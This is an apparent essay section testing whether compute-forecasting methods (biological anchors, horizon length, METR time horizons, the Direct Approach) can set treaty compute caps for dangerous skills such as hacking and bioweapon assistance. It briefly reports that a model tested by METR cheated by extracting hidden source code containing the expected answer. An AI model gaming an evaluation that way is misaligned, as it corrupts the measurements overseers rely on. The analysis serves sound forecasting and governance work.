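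But much of the failure came from the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and controls what it can remember. ARC Prize's standard harness carries forward only the notes a model chooses to write. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored three times as high once it could keep its reasoning from one move to the next and compress long histories. In Zeng and colleagues' harness, the model writes each game's rules as a program, tests the program against what has happened so far, and uses the program to plan its moves. This harness raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13% to 95%, though they reran weak games at a higher effort setting and kept the better result. NVIDIA (2026) similarly raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100% with an agent system around the model. In every case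 E, the effort after training, changed while the training compute stayed the same, so a model may already have enough training compute for an ability that nobody has yet seen it display.

Some of the difficulty also came from having to see the grid. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes text versions of five of the games, which keep as much of the original logic as text allows. Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level of these versions.

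The later successes don't clearly confirm Cotra's estimate either. ARC Prize's table lists no training compute, so the 100% score can't be matched to a FLOP figure. The games are also shorter than the one Cotra had in mind. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, about 500 members of the public tried the games, playing roughly nine per 90-minute session, or about ten minutes each. Using ten minutes instead of an hour would cut her estimate to about 4e24 FLOP. ARC Prize also points out that the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, unlike most of what people do.

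Developers also didn't train these models the way Cotra imagined, on billions of hour-long games. The models learned mostly from other material, and they solved the games by methods no mouse could use. Astra tracked objects and rules in an algebra-like shorthand that it invented as it played, and it needed fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels. So the brain comparison remains untested, even though models now have the skill.

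The comparison can at least rule out very large errors. A requirement of 1e30 FLOP would take 100 million H100 chips about four months, which is beyond any developer, so the true figure for game-learning with current methods must be well below that. It may be far below the compute of the biggest models. ARC Prize (2026) reports that a team called Tufa Labs won an interim prize in June with an entry that used a small open-source language model, which plays by writing and running Python code. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the same team won the final competition in December with 72.56%, and that the winning entries run offline. Most small models do poorly in ARC Prize's own runs (Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82%), so a small model seems to need a good harness. A small model may also owe part of its skill to larger models it learned from, and Aguirre's way of counting would add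 their compute to its total.

### Counting only an expert's years

We can also narrow the target by keeping the human brain's computing rate and shortening the time. Suppose it takes ten years to become a good virologist or penetration tester (someone paid to break into networks with the owner's permission). Ten years at 1e15 FLOP/s is about 3e23 FLOP. That includes nights and weekends. Counting only forty hours a week lowers it to about 7e22 FLOP.

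This is the lifetime anchor with ten years in place of 32, which lowers the estimate by a factor of three, or half an order of magnitude. Cotra's thousandfold adjustment to that anchor, though, is only the median of a distribution with a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude, skewed towards higher values. The same adjustment raises the expert's 3e23 to 3e26, and one standard deviation either way, ignoring the skew, gives a range from 3e21 to 3e31. That range is far wider than the change from shortening the training, and it includes both proposed caps and almost any other cap someone might propose.

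It is also odd to count the brain's computation only from the age of twenty. Ten years of virology lectures can produce a virologist because the student can already read, reason and remember. Either the count has to include the upbringing, which makes it the lifetime anchor again, or it covers only the extra training of a model that already has a general education. In the second case, somebody still has to estimate the compute used for the general education, which is likely to be most of the total.

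The method does better on StarCraft. People reach professional level in a few years, while AlphaStar took about 400,000 years of play, roughly a hundred thousand times as much practice. Yet its training used only about 1e23 FLOP, the same as a human brain uses in three years. The network must have used about 1e10 FLOP per subjective second, a hundred thousandth of a brain's rate, which offsets the extra practice. For StarCraft, then, multiplying an expert's years of practice by the brain's compute gives about the right estimate with no adjustment, and Cotra's thousandfold correction would have made it wrong by a factor of about a thousand.

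This could easily be luck. OpenAI's system for another video game, Dota 2, needed only 7,000 years of practice, so even among games the ratio of machine to human practice varies about sixtyfold. Games also provide unlimited cheap practice and a clear result. Computer security offers some of both, since people can build test networks and see whether an attack worked. Virology offers much less, because experiments take days or weeks and use real materials.

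### Subtracting from full automation

Subtracting from the brain estimate requires a figure for how much easier the narrower skill is. Davidson (2023) gives one in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, though his purpose was to estimate how long it would take to get from AI that could readily do 20% of all cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could do all of them. His model extends Cotra's and uses effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, stated here as the FLOP needed with 2020 algorithms. His best guess is 1e36 FLOP for all tasks and 1e32 for the easiest 20%. That is a gap of four orders of magnitude, though he considers anything from one to eight plausible.

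The estimate of four orders of magnitude comes from weighing several rough indications. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times larger than GPT-2's. Based on his impression of the two models, Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size might take AI from 20% of tasks to all of them, a gap of about five orders of magnitude. Language models also seemed likely to solve some benchmarks with about four orders of magnitude less compute than others.

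Comparing brain size with IQ suggests a smaller gap. People with 10% larger brains score about five IQ points higher on average. He extrapolates this "heroically", as he puts it, to about 120 extra points for a tenfold larger brain, which seems enough to cross the gap. A tenfold larger model needs about a hundred times the training compute, so the gap would be about two orders of magnitude. If instead the first 20% of tasks can be learned from feedback every few seconds and the rest need feedback over months, the gap exceeds five orders of magnitude.

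He also sets upper limits on the gap between the compute needed to automate 20% of tasks and the compute needed to automate all of them. He thought 1e27 effective FLOP would not be enough for 20%, so with full automation at 1e36, the gap had to be under nine orders of magnitude. The largest training run at the time, 3e24 FLOP, gives a looser limit. He states it as 7.5 orders of magnitude, but his own figures imply 11.5.

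This is a reasonable way to estimate a quantity that nobody has measured, but Davidson calls the evidence weak. For a compute cap, if full automation takes 1e36 FLOP, the estimated gap puts the start of substantial automation at 1e32 FLOP. Uncertainty in the gap widens this to anywhere between 1e28 and 1e35. The 1e36 figure is itself uncertain by many orders of magnitude, because it comes from the same sort of biological reasoning as Cotra's.

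But a dangerous skill has no definite place on this scale. Davidson's 20% is whichever tasks are easiest for AI, and breaking into networks might be among the first 20%, the last 20%, or somewhere in between. He also uses "readily" to mean that organisations could profitably adapt to the AI within a year. An attacker does not need a profitable workflow and may need only one success in fifty tries, so the ability could become dangerous well before it counts as automated.

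Another reason for caution, given in Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, is that performance averaged over many tasks tends to rise smoothly with compute, while sudden jumps are more common on narrow tasks. The gap between two averages might be fairly predictable even if the position of any one task is not. Davidson acknowledges this limit. His model can estimate when AI could automate 30% of research and development, but he says it cannot predict superhuman persuasion or deception.

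So the gap is somewhat useful for one of the four test cases, automating AI research. Davidson treats software and hardware research as slightly easier to automate than the economy as a whole, and he thinks AI might be doing 40% of research tasks by the time it could do 20% of economic tasks. For biological weapons or network attacks, anyone who subtracts his four orders of magnitude is assuming the size of the reduction they set out to estimate.

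### What happens to each parameter

The choice of F, the model's FLOP per subjective second, matters most. Cotra could set it for video games because some animals learn new tricks and others barely do. No animal does virology or hacks computers, and no region of the human brain is dedicated to either. Hacking uses language, vision, planning and memory, which together involve most of the brain and also serve everyday tasks. We therefore have no observation that would settle whether hacking takes a whole brain or 1% of one.

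Every tenfold change in F moves the answer by nearly two orders of magnitude. With the horizon fixed at one hour and Cotra's ratio of parameters to F, the formula gives:

| Size of the model | F | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of a mouse brain | 1e11 | 2e25 |
| A mouse brain | 1e12 | 1e27 |
| A hundredth of a human brain | 1e13 | 9e28 |
| A tenth of a human brain | 1e14 | 6e30 |
| A human brain | 1e15 | 4e32 |
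| Ten human brains (Cotra's transformative model) | 1e16 | 2e34 |

F still has some meaning for the novice with a biological weapon, the company network and AI research, because one can ask how much work a person would do in a second and how much compute the model uses for the same work. But the brain no longer helps determine F's value. For a biological design model, even the subjective second doesn't work as a unit, because people have no natural speed for composing protein sequences.

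P, the number of parameters, carries over better to a narrower skill, because a developer can count a network's parameters whatever the network does. But Cotra's method of estimating P in advance doesn't carry over, because it starts from F, which is based on the brain. An estimate of P for hacking has to come from networks that can already do some hacking, and an estimate for a design model has to come from networks already trained on proteins. Estimating P this way is sensible, but it no longer uses a biological anchor.

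The genome anchor does not apply to a skill as narrow as virology. Cotra notes that a careful version would estimate what fraction of the genome serves the relevant features of the brain. Evolution did select for efficient learning, but no part of the genome serves virology specifically. Mice and people also have genomes of about the same size, so the anchor assigns the same 7.5e8 parameters to the tricks a mouse can learn and to scientific research.

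Her evidence against this anchor was that nobody had trained a game-learning system for under $3 million. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the $3 million figure assumes one learning signal per parameter. Her usual formula gives about 28 per parameter at that size, which raises the compute from 2.7e23 to about 8e24 FLOP and the cost to nearly $80 million. That is still only a third of the cost of her ordinary game-learning network, and she found it unsurprising that nobody had trained that one.

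The evolution anchor can't be scaled down to these skills either. One can imagine counting the computation that went into evolving eyes, but virology is little more than a century old and hacking is younger, so natural selection has not shaped either one. The only computation left to count is that of evolution as a whole, so the anchor gives the same estimate, 1e41 FLOP, for every skill.

Even this figure is less certain than it appears. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) collects attempts to revise it. Its own estimate, based on the sunlight that has reached the Earth and the efficiency of the human body, is about 2e40 FLOP. Other critics, who wanted to include the physical environment, got 1e45 from a thermodynamic limit and 1e60 from simulating the planet's molecules. If 1e41 FLOP is enough for transformative AI, it is presumably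 enough for hacking too, but no treaty will set its limit that high.

Cotra's weights are her judgements about the *transformative* model that would take the least compute to train. Part of her case for long horizons is that such a model must learn new jobs as it goes along, which a model that only breaks into networks might not have to do. Applying the same weights to a different target would therefore need a new justification.

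The correction Cotra applied before weighting the anchors also fails for some narrower skills. Cotra ruled out any requirement below 1e23 FLOP and discounted values up to 1e27, because a company would already have trained such a profitable model if it took so little compute. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10% of the short horizon's. Training a model to help with biological weapons would not have been profitable, so the discount has no basis for that target and the low values should be restored. The discount might partly hold for network attacks, since companies pay for legitimate work finding security flaws.

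### The general abilities underneath

A defender of the anchors can answer that this argument wrongly treats skills as independent. Virology and hacking both build on reading, reasoning, planning and learning from mistakes, and a comparison with the whole brain is a comparison with those general abilities. Once a model has them, learning the specialist knowledge may take very little extra compute.

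The record of language models supports this. Epoch AI discusses the transfer gap, which limits how far general training can help with a particular task. The gap between language tasks looks small, because models such as GPT-4 did well at a wide variety of tasks with hardly any task-specific training. The ARC-AGI-3 games are further evidence, since the models that beat them were general ones. If hacking is similar, its danger-onset compute is close to the compute needed to train a generally competent model, and Cotra's method is at least meant to estimate the right quantity.

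I think this reply is correct about how language models acquire skills — but it rescues less of the method than it seems to.

This approach gives every language-based skill roughly the same estimate, so a treaty's drafters cannot use it to work out which danger comes first. It also leaves open how much general competence is enough. A model that coaches a beginner through two difficult steps needs less than one that replaces a research team, but estimating how much less in FLOP requires choosing a value of F again. Nor does the approach cover skills that a network can learn in isolation, such as AlphaStar's game-playing or biological design, which don't require the ability to read. Epoch AI itself expects larger transfer gaps outside language, and gives robotics as an example.

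In 2022 Jacob Cannell, who writes about the efficiency of brains and computers, made a more ambitious attempt to connect the two. He dropped the horizon and the parameter formula. In his model, the ability of a well-designed system, whether brain or network, depends on its net training compute, which is its operations per second multiplied by the time it spends learning. He placed animals, parts of brains and artificial networks on that scale. He estimates about 1e17 operations for a honey bee, 2e21 for a cat, 2e22 for a raven and 1e25 for a person.

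His best cases compare a network with a part of the brain that does the same job. He puts both a monkey's visual cortex and OpenAI's image-recognition model CLIP at 1e21 operations. He puts the language areas of the human brain at 1e24, close to the 6e23 for DeepMind's language model Chinchilla. Brain-imaging studies he cites also find similar internal representations in language models and those areas. So scaling the estimate down to part of the brain seems to work fairly well for vision and language, which have dedicated brain regions.

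AI systems are harder to compare with whole animals. Cannell ranked VPT, a network that plays Minecraft, somewhere between a cat and a raven, and at first wrote that it played as well as expert humans. An organiser of a Minecraft competition for AI objected and rated it well below a cat, and Cannell withdrew the claim about experts. Although compute can be measured, estimates of ability in these comparisons often rest on someone's impression of what an animal can do.

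The model gives two very different estimates for a dangerous skill. If hacking or virology depends mostly on language and general reasoning, it should appear between 1e24 and 1e25 FLOP, which is one to ten times MIRI's cap. But Cannell's list also includes AlphaGo, which played Go at professional level after about 5e20 operations, more than a lizard's brain uses in a lifetime of learning and less than a cat's. Cannell expects specialised systems to arrive earlier than general ones, by an amount that depends on how broad and complex the task is, but he gives no way to measure that before someone has trained the system. If some part of hacking is more like Go than like language, it could need two thousand times less compute than MIRI's cap.

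## Horizon length and the duration of dangerous tasks

Horizon length, H, looks easier to adapt to a narrow skill than brain size because dangerous tasks have durations, but H does not measure the length of a task. Someone who used task length anyway would set H to 80 hours for a company network break-in that takes a skilled team two working weeks. With Cotra's central values for everything else, the formula would then give about 2e36 FLOP, compared with 2e32 for her short-horizon median of 32 seconds.

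### What effective horizon length measures

Cotra, quoted in the AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon*, defines horizon length (H) as the average amount of data a model has to process before one can tell, at a given level of confidence, whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. She converts that amount into subjective seconds. Training consists of many small changes, so H is roughly how much experience it takes to judge one of them. The evidence arrives with the next word for a model that predicts the next word, but it might take months for a model that runs a company.

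The horizon length H grows when feedback is delayed, rare or noisy, when luck far outweighs skill in determining outcomes, and when very important situations rarely come up.

H can therefore be much shorter than the task. A game of Dota 2 lasts about 20 minutes, but Cotra notes that OpenAI's system learned to play it well with a horizon of about two minutes. Setting H to the length of a game would have overestimated the training compute tenfold. The system was mediocre at whole-game strategy but so good at fast combat that it still beat people. A network intruder might likewise succeed with excellent technique and a poor overall plan.

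Cotra gives an invented example of how this can happen. An agent has to learn to control a complicated body, which is hard but gives feedback at every step. It also has to learn which direction to walk in, which is simple but gives feedback only after 10,000 steps. If it needs a million examples of the first task and a hundred of the second, the average horizon is (1,000,000 × 1 + 100 × 10,000) / 1,000,100, or about two steps.

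H can also be much longer than the task. Suppose a hacking exercise takes ten minutes and an untrained model succeeds once in a thousand attempts. If only success earns a reward, the model gets one reward for every 10,000 minutes of practice, which is about a week.

### From duration to compute

In Cotra's formula, raising the effective horizon length H from 32 seconds to 8.8 hours, the medians of her short and medium ranges, multiplies training compute by about a thousand. This proportionality is part of her definition of *effective* horizon length and does not apply to the length of a task.

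In a digit-labelling experiment, Hilton and colleagues counted how many attempts a network needed to reach 99% accuracy as they widened the window of actions over which it had to spread the credit for each reward. The count was close to a + b·h, where h is the width of the window, a is the number of attempts needed even with instant credit, and b·h is the number of extra attempts caused by uncertainty about which action earned the reward. The fit was worse for short windows and large networks.

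If the fixed part, a, equals the practice that an hour of horizon would add, then going from 32 seconds to 8.8 hours multiplies the practice needed by (3,600 + 31,680) / (3,600 + 32), or about ten, instead of the roughly one thousand it would be if a were zero. Hilton and colleagues don't know whether a is ever negligible in realistic tasks. Their experiment also left out exploration, which is the search for any behaviour that earns a reward at all. Long tasks might need much more exploration.

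Most real skills mix short and long horizons. In Cotra's mixed-horizon model, where a higher q shifts training examples towards the shorter of ten horizons, the averages for her two values of q break down as follows:

- q = 0.8: 409 seconds from the nine shorter horizons plus 512 from the longest, or about 15 minutes
- q = 0.2: 3.8 million seconds from the nine shorter horizons plus 134 million from the longest, or about 4.4 years

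Changing this one fraction moves the compute estimate by a factor of 150,000. Even when q is 0.8, examples that last 32 years account for more than half of the average, though only about one in two million is that long.

A narrower target can reduce this range because it may not need the longest examples. If nothing in a network intrusion requires a horizon above 100,000 seconds (28 hours), the average horizon is 57 seconds when q is 0.8 and 9.4 hours when q is 0.2. These averages still differ by a factor of 600, but that is much less than the factor of 150,000 with longer horizons included. The reduction depends on knowing that the longer horizons are unnecessary, and q remains a guess.

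### Horizons for the four test cases

The values below are guesses based on where the training signal might come from. The last column compares the compute with that for a 32-second horizon, with F and P held fixed.

| Target | Time people need | Low H | High H | Compute relative to H = 32 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice and biological weapon | Months or more | 1 second: imitate expert text | 10 hours: see whether the advice worked | 0.03 to 1,100 times |
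| Defended company network | Days to weeks | 1 minute: see what each command returns | 80 hours: learn only from the final result | 2 to 9,000 times |
| AI research | Months | 10 minutes: score a small experiment | 2,000 hours: judge a year's research | 19 to 225,000 times |
| Biological design model | No comparable human task | Undefined | Undefined | Undefined |

Laboratory work takes days or weeks, but the high value for the novice is shorter than that would suggest because H counts only what the model processes, and the model processes nothing while an experiment runs. Cotra makes a similar point about tasks in which an agent acts only at the beginning and the consequences then play out without it. Slow experiments would delay anyone who trained a model this way and take up laboratory space, but they would not add FLOP, so a compute cap would not account for the delay.

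Breaking into company networks is the most favourable case for a short horizon. Cotra lists security among the professions in which people solve new, fairly self-contained problems in hours or days. An attacker can also see immediately whether a command worked. The high horizon-length value assumes that a developer ignores this feedback and rewards only complete break-ins, which would be a wasteful way to train.

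AI research has both fast and slow feedback. A program runs or crashes within minutes, but it can take a year to find out whether a line of research was worth pursuing.

The horizon length H is undefined for a biological design model because H is measured in subjective seconds, which have no meaning for protein sequences. The model still gets a training signal, usually from predicting the next piece of a sequence.

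The three defined ranges for the horizon length H each span about four orders of magnitude, compared with nine for Cotra's transformative model, so a narrower target makes H less uncertain. Each range is still wider than the gap between the caps MIRI and Aguirre propose. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about how someone would train the model, and knowing more about the task would not remove it.

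*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* describes two ways to narrow the range further. Developers could train many models on the task and fit a scaling law, but only a handful of organisations can do this well. Forecasters could instead reason about the task's feedback loops, but this tends to give an overestimate, because a person learning to run a company picks up many of the relevant lessons in much less than a year.

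### Time horizons measured in 2026

Horizon length is also often confused with the time horizon published by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks (2025)* defines the 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR times human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, runs the model on the same tasks, and finds the task length at which the model's success rate falls to 50%.

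METR (2026) cautions that a model's time horizon is not how long it can work on its own, since it might finish a "five-hour" task in ten minutes. The time horizon also differs from H, because it describes what a trained model can do, while H describes how much experience the training needed per useful signal. By METR's formal definition, the human participants had a time horizon of about an hour, because many gave up on long tasks, but this does not imply that people learn only from feedback that arrives within an hour.

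Measured horizon lengths have risen quickly. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. In January she guessed that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought that guess was much too low. *METR Time Horizons* estimates growth of about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024.

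These numbers are rough. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because the model could already do nearly everything in the test. METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours, and estimated the rest. In a further analysis, METR (2026) found that most reasonable changes to the statistical model would lower the recent 50% figures, though usually not beyond the published intervals. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how it treated cheating. For example, in one task the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer.

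Even within software, the time a task takes humans is an uneven guide to its difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty barely rises between tasks that take humans two minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

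The figures also depend on the kind of work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths at 80% success on real work inside OpenAI and Google with estimates extrapolated from METR's results. The extrapolations come out 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), an update from METR, adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse on work that calls for judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

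The UK's National Cyber Security Centre states its view of AI hacking in the title of *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). One can construct a time horizon for cyber tasks, like METR's, by timing professionals on hacking exercises. This would help define K, the capability whose compute one wants to estimate. But it would not determine H, because two developers could reach the same score with very different amounts of feedback.

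Time horizons can still inform a compute estimate without going through H. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models METR's time horizon as a function of training compute and algorithms. Compute and time horizons both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, but algorithms also improved over that period, so we cannot tell from the trend alone how much of the growth in time horizons came from larger training runs and how much came from better methods.

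### Day-long work from short-horizon training

Astral Codex Ten's retrospective uses METR's results to judge Cotra's anchors. It concludes that the "seconds" anchor is ruled out, because models can already do most tasks that take people seconds and are approaching tasks that take a full day. This treats H as the length of task a model can handle. But Cotra's short-horizon hypothesis concerns a *brain-sized* network, and nobody has trained one with the 1e31 FLOP she assigns to that case, so the failure of smaller models to transform the economy doesn't refute it.

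If anything, the results support the hypothesis. The AI Futures Project guessed that about 90% of training was next-token prediction and another 9% was simple coding problems and short essays. Models trained on something like this mixture now do work that takes a person a day. Part of the explanation may be that experts write down what they learned over years, so a model can pick up from one paragraph a lesson that took the writer a decade of failed projects to learn. Cotra anticipated this when she listed imitation of people among the ways to shorten H.

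But developers also use reinforcement learning, which has a longer horizon because it rewards a model for the outcome of a whole task. Its share of training compute has been growing. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* suggests estimating each phase of training separately, using a different horizon for each, though its author had not tested the idea.

A rough calculation shows why that matters. Take a network with 100 billion parameters that learns from 1.5 trillion tokens, at a cost of 9e23 FLOP. At a reading speed of about five tokens a second, each subjective second of training costs 6 × 1e11 × 5 = 3e12 FLOP. Then:

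- adding a million practice tasks of 8.8 hours each: 1e6 × 31,680 × 3e12 ≈ 1e23 FLOP
- making all 1.5 trillion examples 8.8 hours long: 1.5e12 × 31,680 × 3e12 ≈ 1.4e29 FLOP

The first option increases training compute by about a tenth, and the second multiplies it by 160,000. Whether a million tasks would be enough depends on how much the model has already learned from text. If roughly that many are enough, a model can learn day-long work while its average horizon stays below a second.

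This counts against the medium and long horizon anchors as estimates for coding or hacking, where a computer can check the result. The anchors remain plausible for work whose results take a long time to appear. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction, and the models METR tested did badly on such work. Cotra's main argument for long horizons was that a transformative model must learn unfamiliar jobs as efficiently as a person does, which a day of competent programming does little to test.

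For a compute cap, the relevant horizon length H is the shortest that any workable training method allows. H is probably seconds or minutes for network attacks and for advice that an expert could have written down, so it adds little to the compute needed to train a generally competent model. For a model that has to choose research directions or design a weapon unlike anything in the literature, H could add several orders of magnitude if no faster training signal can replace the final result.

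## How the Direct Approach turns prediction error into a compute estimate

The Direct Approach uses a scaling law, a length of text, and a guess at how good people are at spotting machine writing, rather than brain size or horizon length. Two formulas link these inputs. One gives the number of tokens a judge must read to recognise a model with a given loss, and the other gives the compute needed to reach that loss.

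### From loss to a judge's verdict

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on the token that actually comes next is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave that token, measured in nats. The loss is 0.69 nats if the probability was one half and 4.6 nats if it was 1%.

Even a perfect predictor would have some loss, because writers are not fully predictable. After "She opened the", a writer might continue with "door", "letter" or "meeting". The average loss of a perfect predictor is the entropy of the text. A real model's probabilities are also somewhat wrong, which adds a further loss called the divergence:

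loss = entropy of human text + divergence

Barnett and Besiroglu use the fact that divergence also measures evidence. An ideal judge would know the exact probability that people and the model would each write a given word. If people would use a certain word 20% of the time at some point in a text and the model 10%, seeing that word doubles the odds that a person is writing, which provides ln 2, or about 0.69, nats of evidence. The average evidence per token of human text equals the divergence.

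The judge starts at even odds, adds up the evidence, and stops when 90% sure either way. That takes odds of nine to one, or ln 9 ≈ 2.20 nats of evidence. This is a sequential test, which Abraham Wald analysed in 1945. The judge is then right 90% of the time, so the average evidence for the correct answer at stopping is 0.9 × 2.20 − 0.1 × 2.20 ≈ 1.76 nats. With a divergence of 0.1 nats per token, the judge needs about 18 tokens on average.

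Human judges are slower. Barnett and Besiroglu divide each of the judge's updates by a constant, the slowdown factor. They show that a judge who weighs clues correctly but notices only one in fifty takes the same time on average as one who notices every clue and updates a fiftieth as much. The number of tokens a human judge needs is then:

k-performance ≈ 1.76 × slowdown factor / reducible loss

This formula uses the reducible loss in place of the divergence, so it assumes that the scaling law's constant term equals the entropy of human text. It also assumes that language is stationary and ergodic, meaning that its statistical patterns never change and that one long enough sample would show them all. Barnett and Besiroglu acknowledge that real language is not like this.

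A further approximation matters more. Developers measure loss on human text, so the divergence measures the evidence a judge gains from reading human writing, not the model's. The two are about equal if the model is slightly wrong everywhere, but not if it makes rare, glaring mistakes. Suppose a model is perfect except that one token in a thousand is something no person would write. This adds only 0.001 nats to its loss, so under the formula, an ideal judge would need about 1,760 tokens and a judge with a slowdown of 53 would need about 94,000. But anyone reading the model's output would identify the model at the first such token, after 1,000 tokens on average.

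Real models have a milder form of this problem. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) tested four families of models by having them continue Wikipedia passages, stories and computer programs. The models' output became steadily less predictable as it grew longer, while human text did not. When a model produces an odd token, that token becomes part of its input and makes the next one odder. On prose, larger models drifted only slightly less, and the measured trend implies that reducing the drift tenfold could take ten billion times as much data.

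The usual remedy is to stop the model from sampling unlikely tokens, which improves the writing but raises the loss. The model's text can therefore become harder for a person to distinguish from human writing while the loss gets worse, and the formula does not account for this.

### From loss to compute

The scaling law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the DeepMind paper that introduced Chinchilla. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted this formula to the results:

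loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The second term is the loss due to the network's limited size, and the third is the loss due to limited training. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and training tokens. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the two reducible terms are 0.083 and 0.163, which add up to about 0.247. An ideal judge would recognise its output after seven tokens. A human judge with a slowdown of 53 would need about 380 tokens, or nearly 300 words.

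Training compute C is about 6ND, and the split between N and D that minimises loss is:

- N = G × (C/6)^a, where a = β/(α + β)
- D = (C/6)^b / G, where b = α/(α + β)
- G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α + β))

Barnett and Besiroglu print G without the exponent 1/(α + β), which Hoffmann and colleagues include. With these constants the omission changes the answer by less than 1%. Substituting the best split into the formula for loss gives:

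reducible loss ≈ 814 × (C/6)^−0.1535

The other two inputs are guesses that Barnett and Besiroglu collected from Epoch's staff. They put the slowdown factor between 9.85 and 289, and the required length of text between 3,129 and 141,714 tokens, where each range runs from the 15th to the 85th percentile. The geometric midpoints are about 53 and 21,000. The calculation for these central values is:

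- reducible loss needed: 1.76 × 53.4 / 21,058 ≈ 0.00445 nats per token
- C/6 = (814 / 0.00445)^6.513 ≈ 1.9e34
- training compute: C ≈ 1.1e35 FLOP

This happens to be close to the 3e34 FLOP of Cotra's medium-horizon anchor, which she estimated from entirely different inputs. The model would have 4e15 parameters, roughly 60,000 times as many as Chinchilla, and would be trained on 4.6e18 tokens, roughly three million times as many.

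### The effect of small changes in the inputs

Each tenfold increase in compute removes only about 30% of the reducible loss, so reducing that loss tenfold takes 6.5 orders of magnitude more compute. The required loss is proportional to the slowdown factor and inversely proportional to the required length. Requiring ten times as much text therefore raises the estimate by 6.5 orders of magnitude, and so does assuming a sharper judge, with a slowdown factor one-tenth as large. Doubling the length or halving the slowdown factor multiplies the estimate by about 90. K-performance grows roughly as the 0.15 power of compute, so the relationship that Barnett and Besiroglu call linear is a straight line only on logarithmic axes.

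Some choices that look minor therefore change the estimate a lot. Epoch AI based the required length on a typical scientific paper, which it put at 5,600 tokens, but the midpoint of the staff's guesses is nearly four times longer. Using 5,600 tokens would lower the estimate from 1.1e35 to 2e31 FLOP. Requiring the judge to be 99% sure instead of 90% would lower it about 460-fold, because the judge would then need more text to recognise a given model.

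The staff's range for the slowdown factor gives 2e30 to 7e39 FLOP when the length is fixed at its midpoint, and their range for the length gives 5e29 to 3e40 FLOP when the slowdown is fixed instead. If the two are independent and lognormal, the middle 70% of the combined distribution runs from 7e27 to 2e42 FLOP, or about 14 orders of magnitude. Barnett and Besiroglu had criticised the biological anchors for a distribution that spanned more than 20 orders of magnitude, so their own range is only a modest improvement.

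### The corrected Chinchilla constants

These figures also assume that the constants in the scaling law are right, but *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) found that they were not. The team included both people who developed the Direct Approach. They did not have DeepMind's data, so they estimated the results of 245 training runs from a published chart by converting the colour of each dot into a loss, to an accuracy of about 0.01.

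The published formula fitted these points badly, for two reasons. DeepMind's paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which overstates the third term by about 13% for a typical dataset. The program that searched for the best constants had also stopped too early, as DeepMind's researchers later confirmed. Two other results had already suggested a problem. Error bars as narrow as those reported would have required about 600,000 training runs, and the formula gave an optimal ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter for a model of Chinchilla's size, whereas DeepMind had trained Chinchilla on 20.

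The corrected constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2,085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. The table shows the central calculation with each set of constants, using the same slowdown and required length.

| Constants | Central estimate (FLOP) | Orders of magnitude per tenfold change in either input |
|---|---|---|
| Original, as published | 1.1e35 | 6.5 |
| Original, before rounding | 5.8e34 | 6.5 |
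| Corrected, without five outliers | 2.8e32 | 5.6 |
| Corrected, with all 245 runs | 1.3e31 | 5.1 |

The correction lowers the central estimate by a factor of 400 and the training data by a factor of about 200, to 2.3e16 tokens. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five runs that had very few tokens for their size and fitted poorly. Including them lowers the estimate by another factor of 20, but raises the standard error of B to five times its value. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios, found the same pattern when it reran Epoch's forecasting code in May 2024. The corrected constants brought forward the forecast date of transformative AI, and including the five runs brought it forward much further.

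Five small training runs can matter this much because the extrapolation is so long. A run with DeepMind's largest network and its largest dataset would have taken about 5e22 FLOP, so even the corrected estimate lies almost ten orders of magnitude beyond the data.

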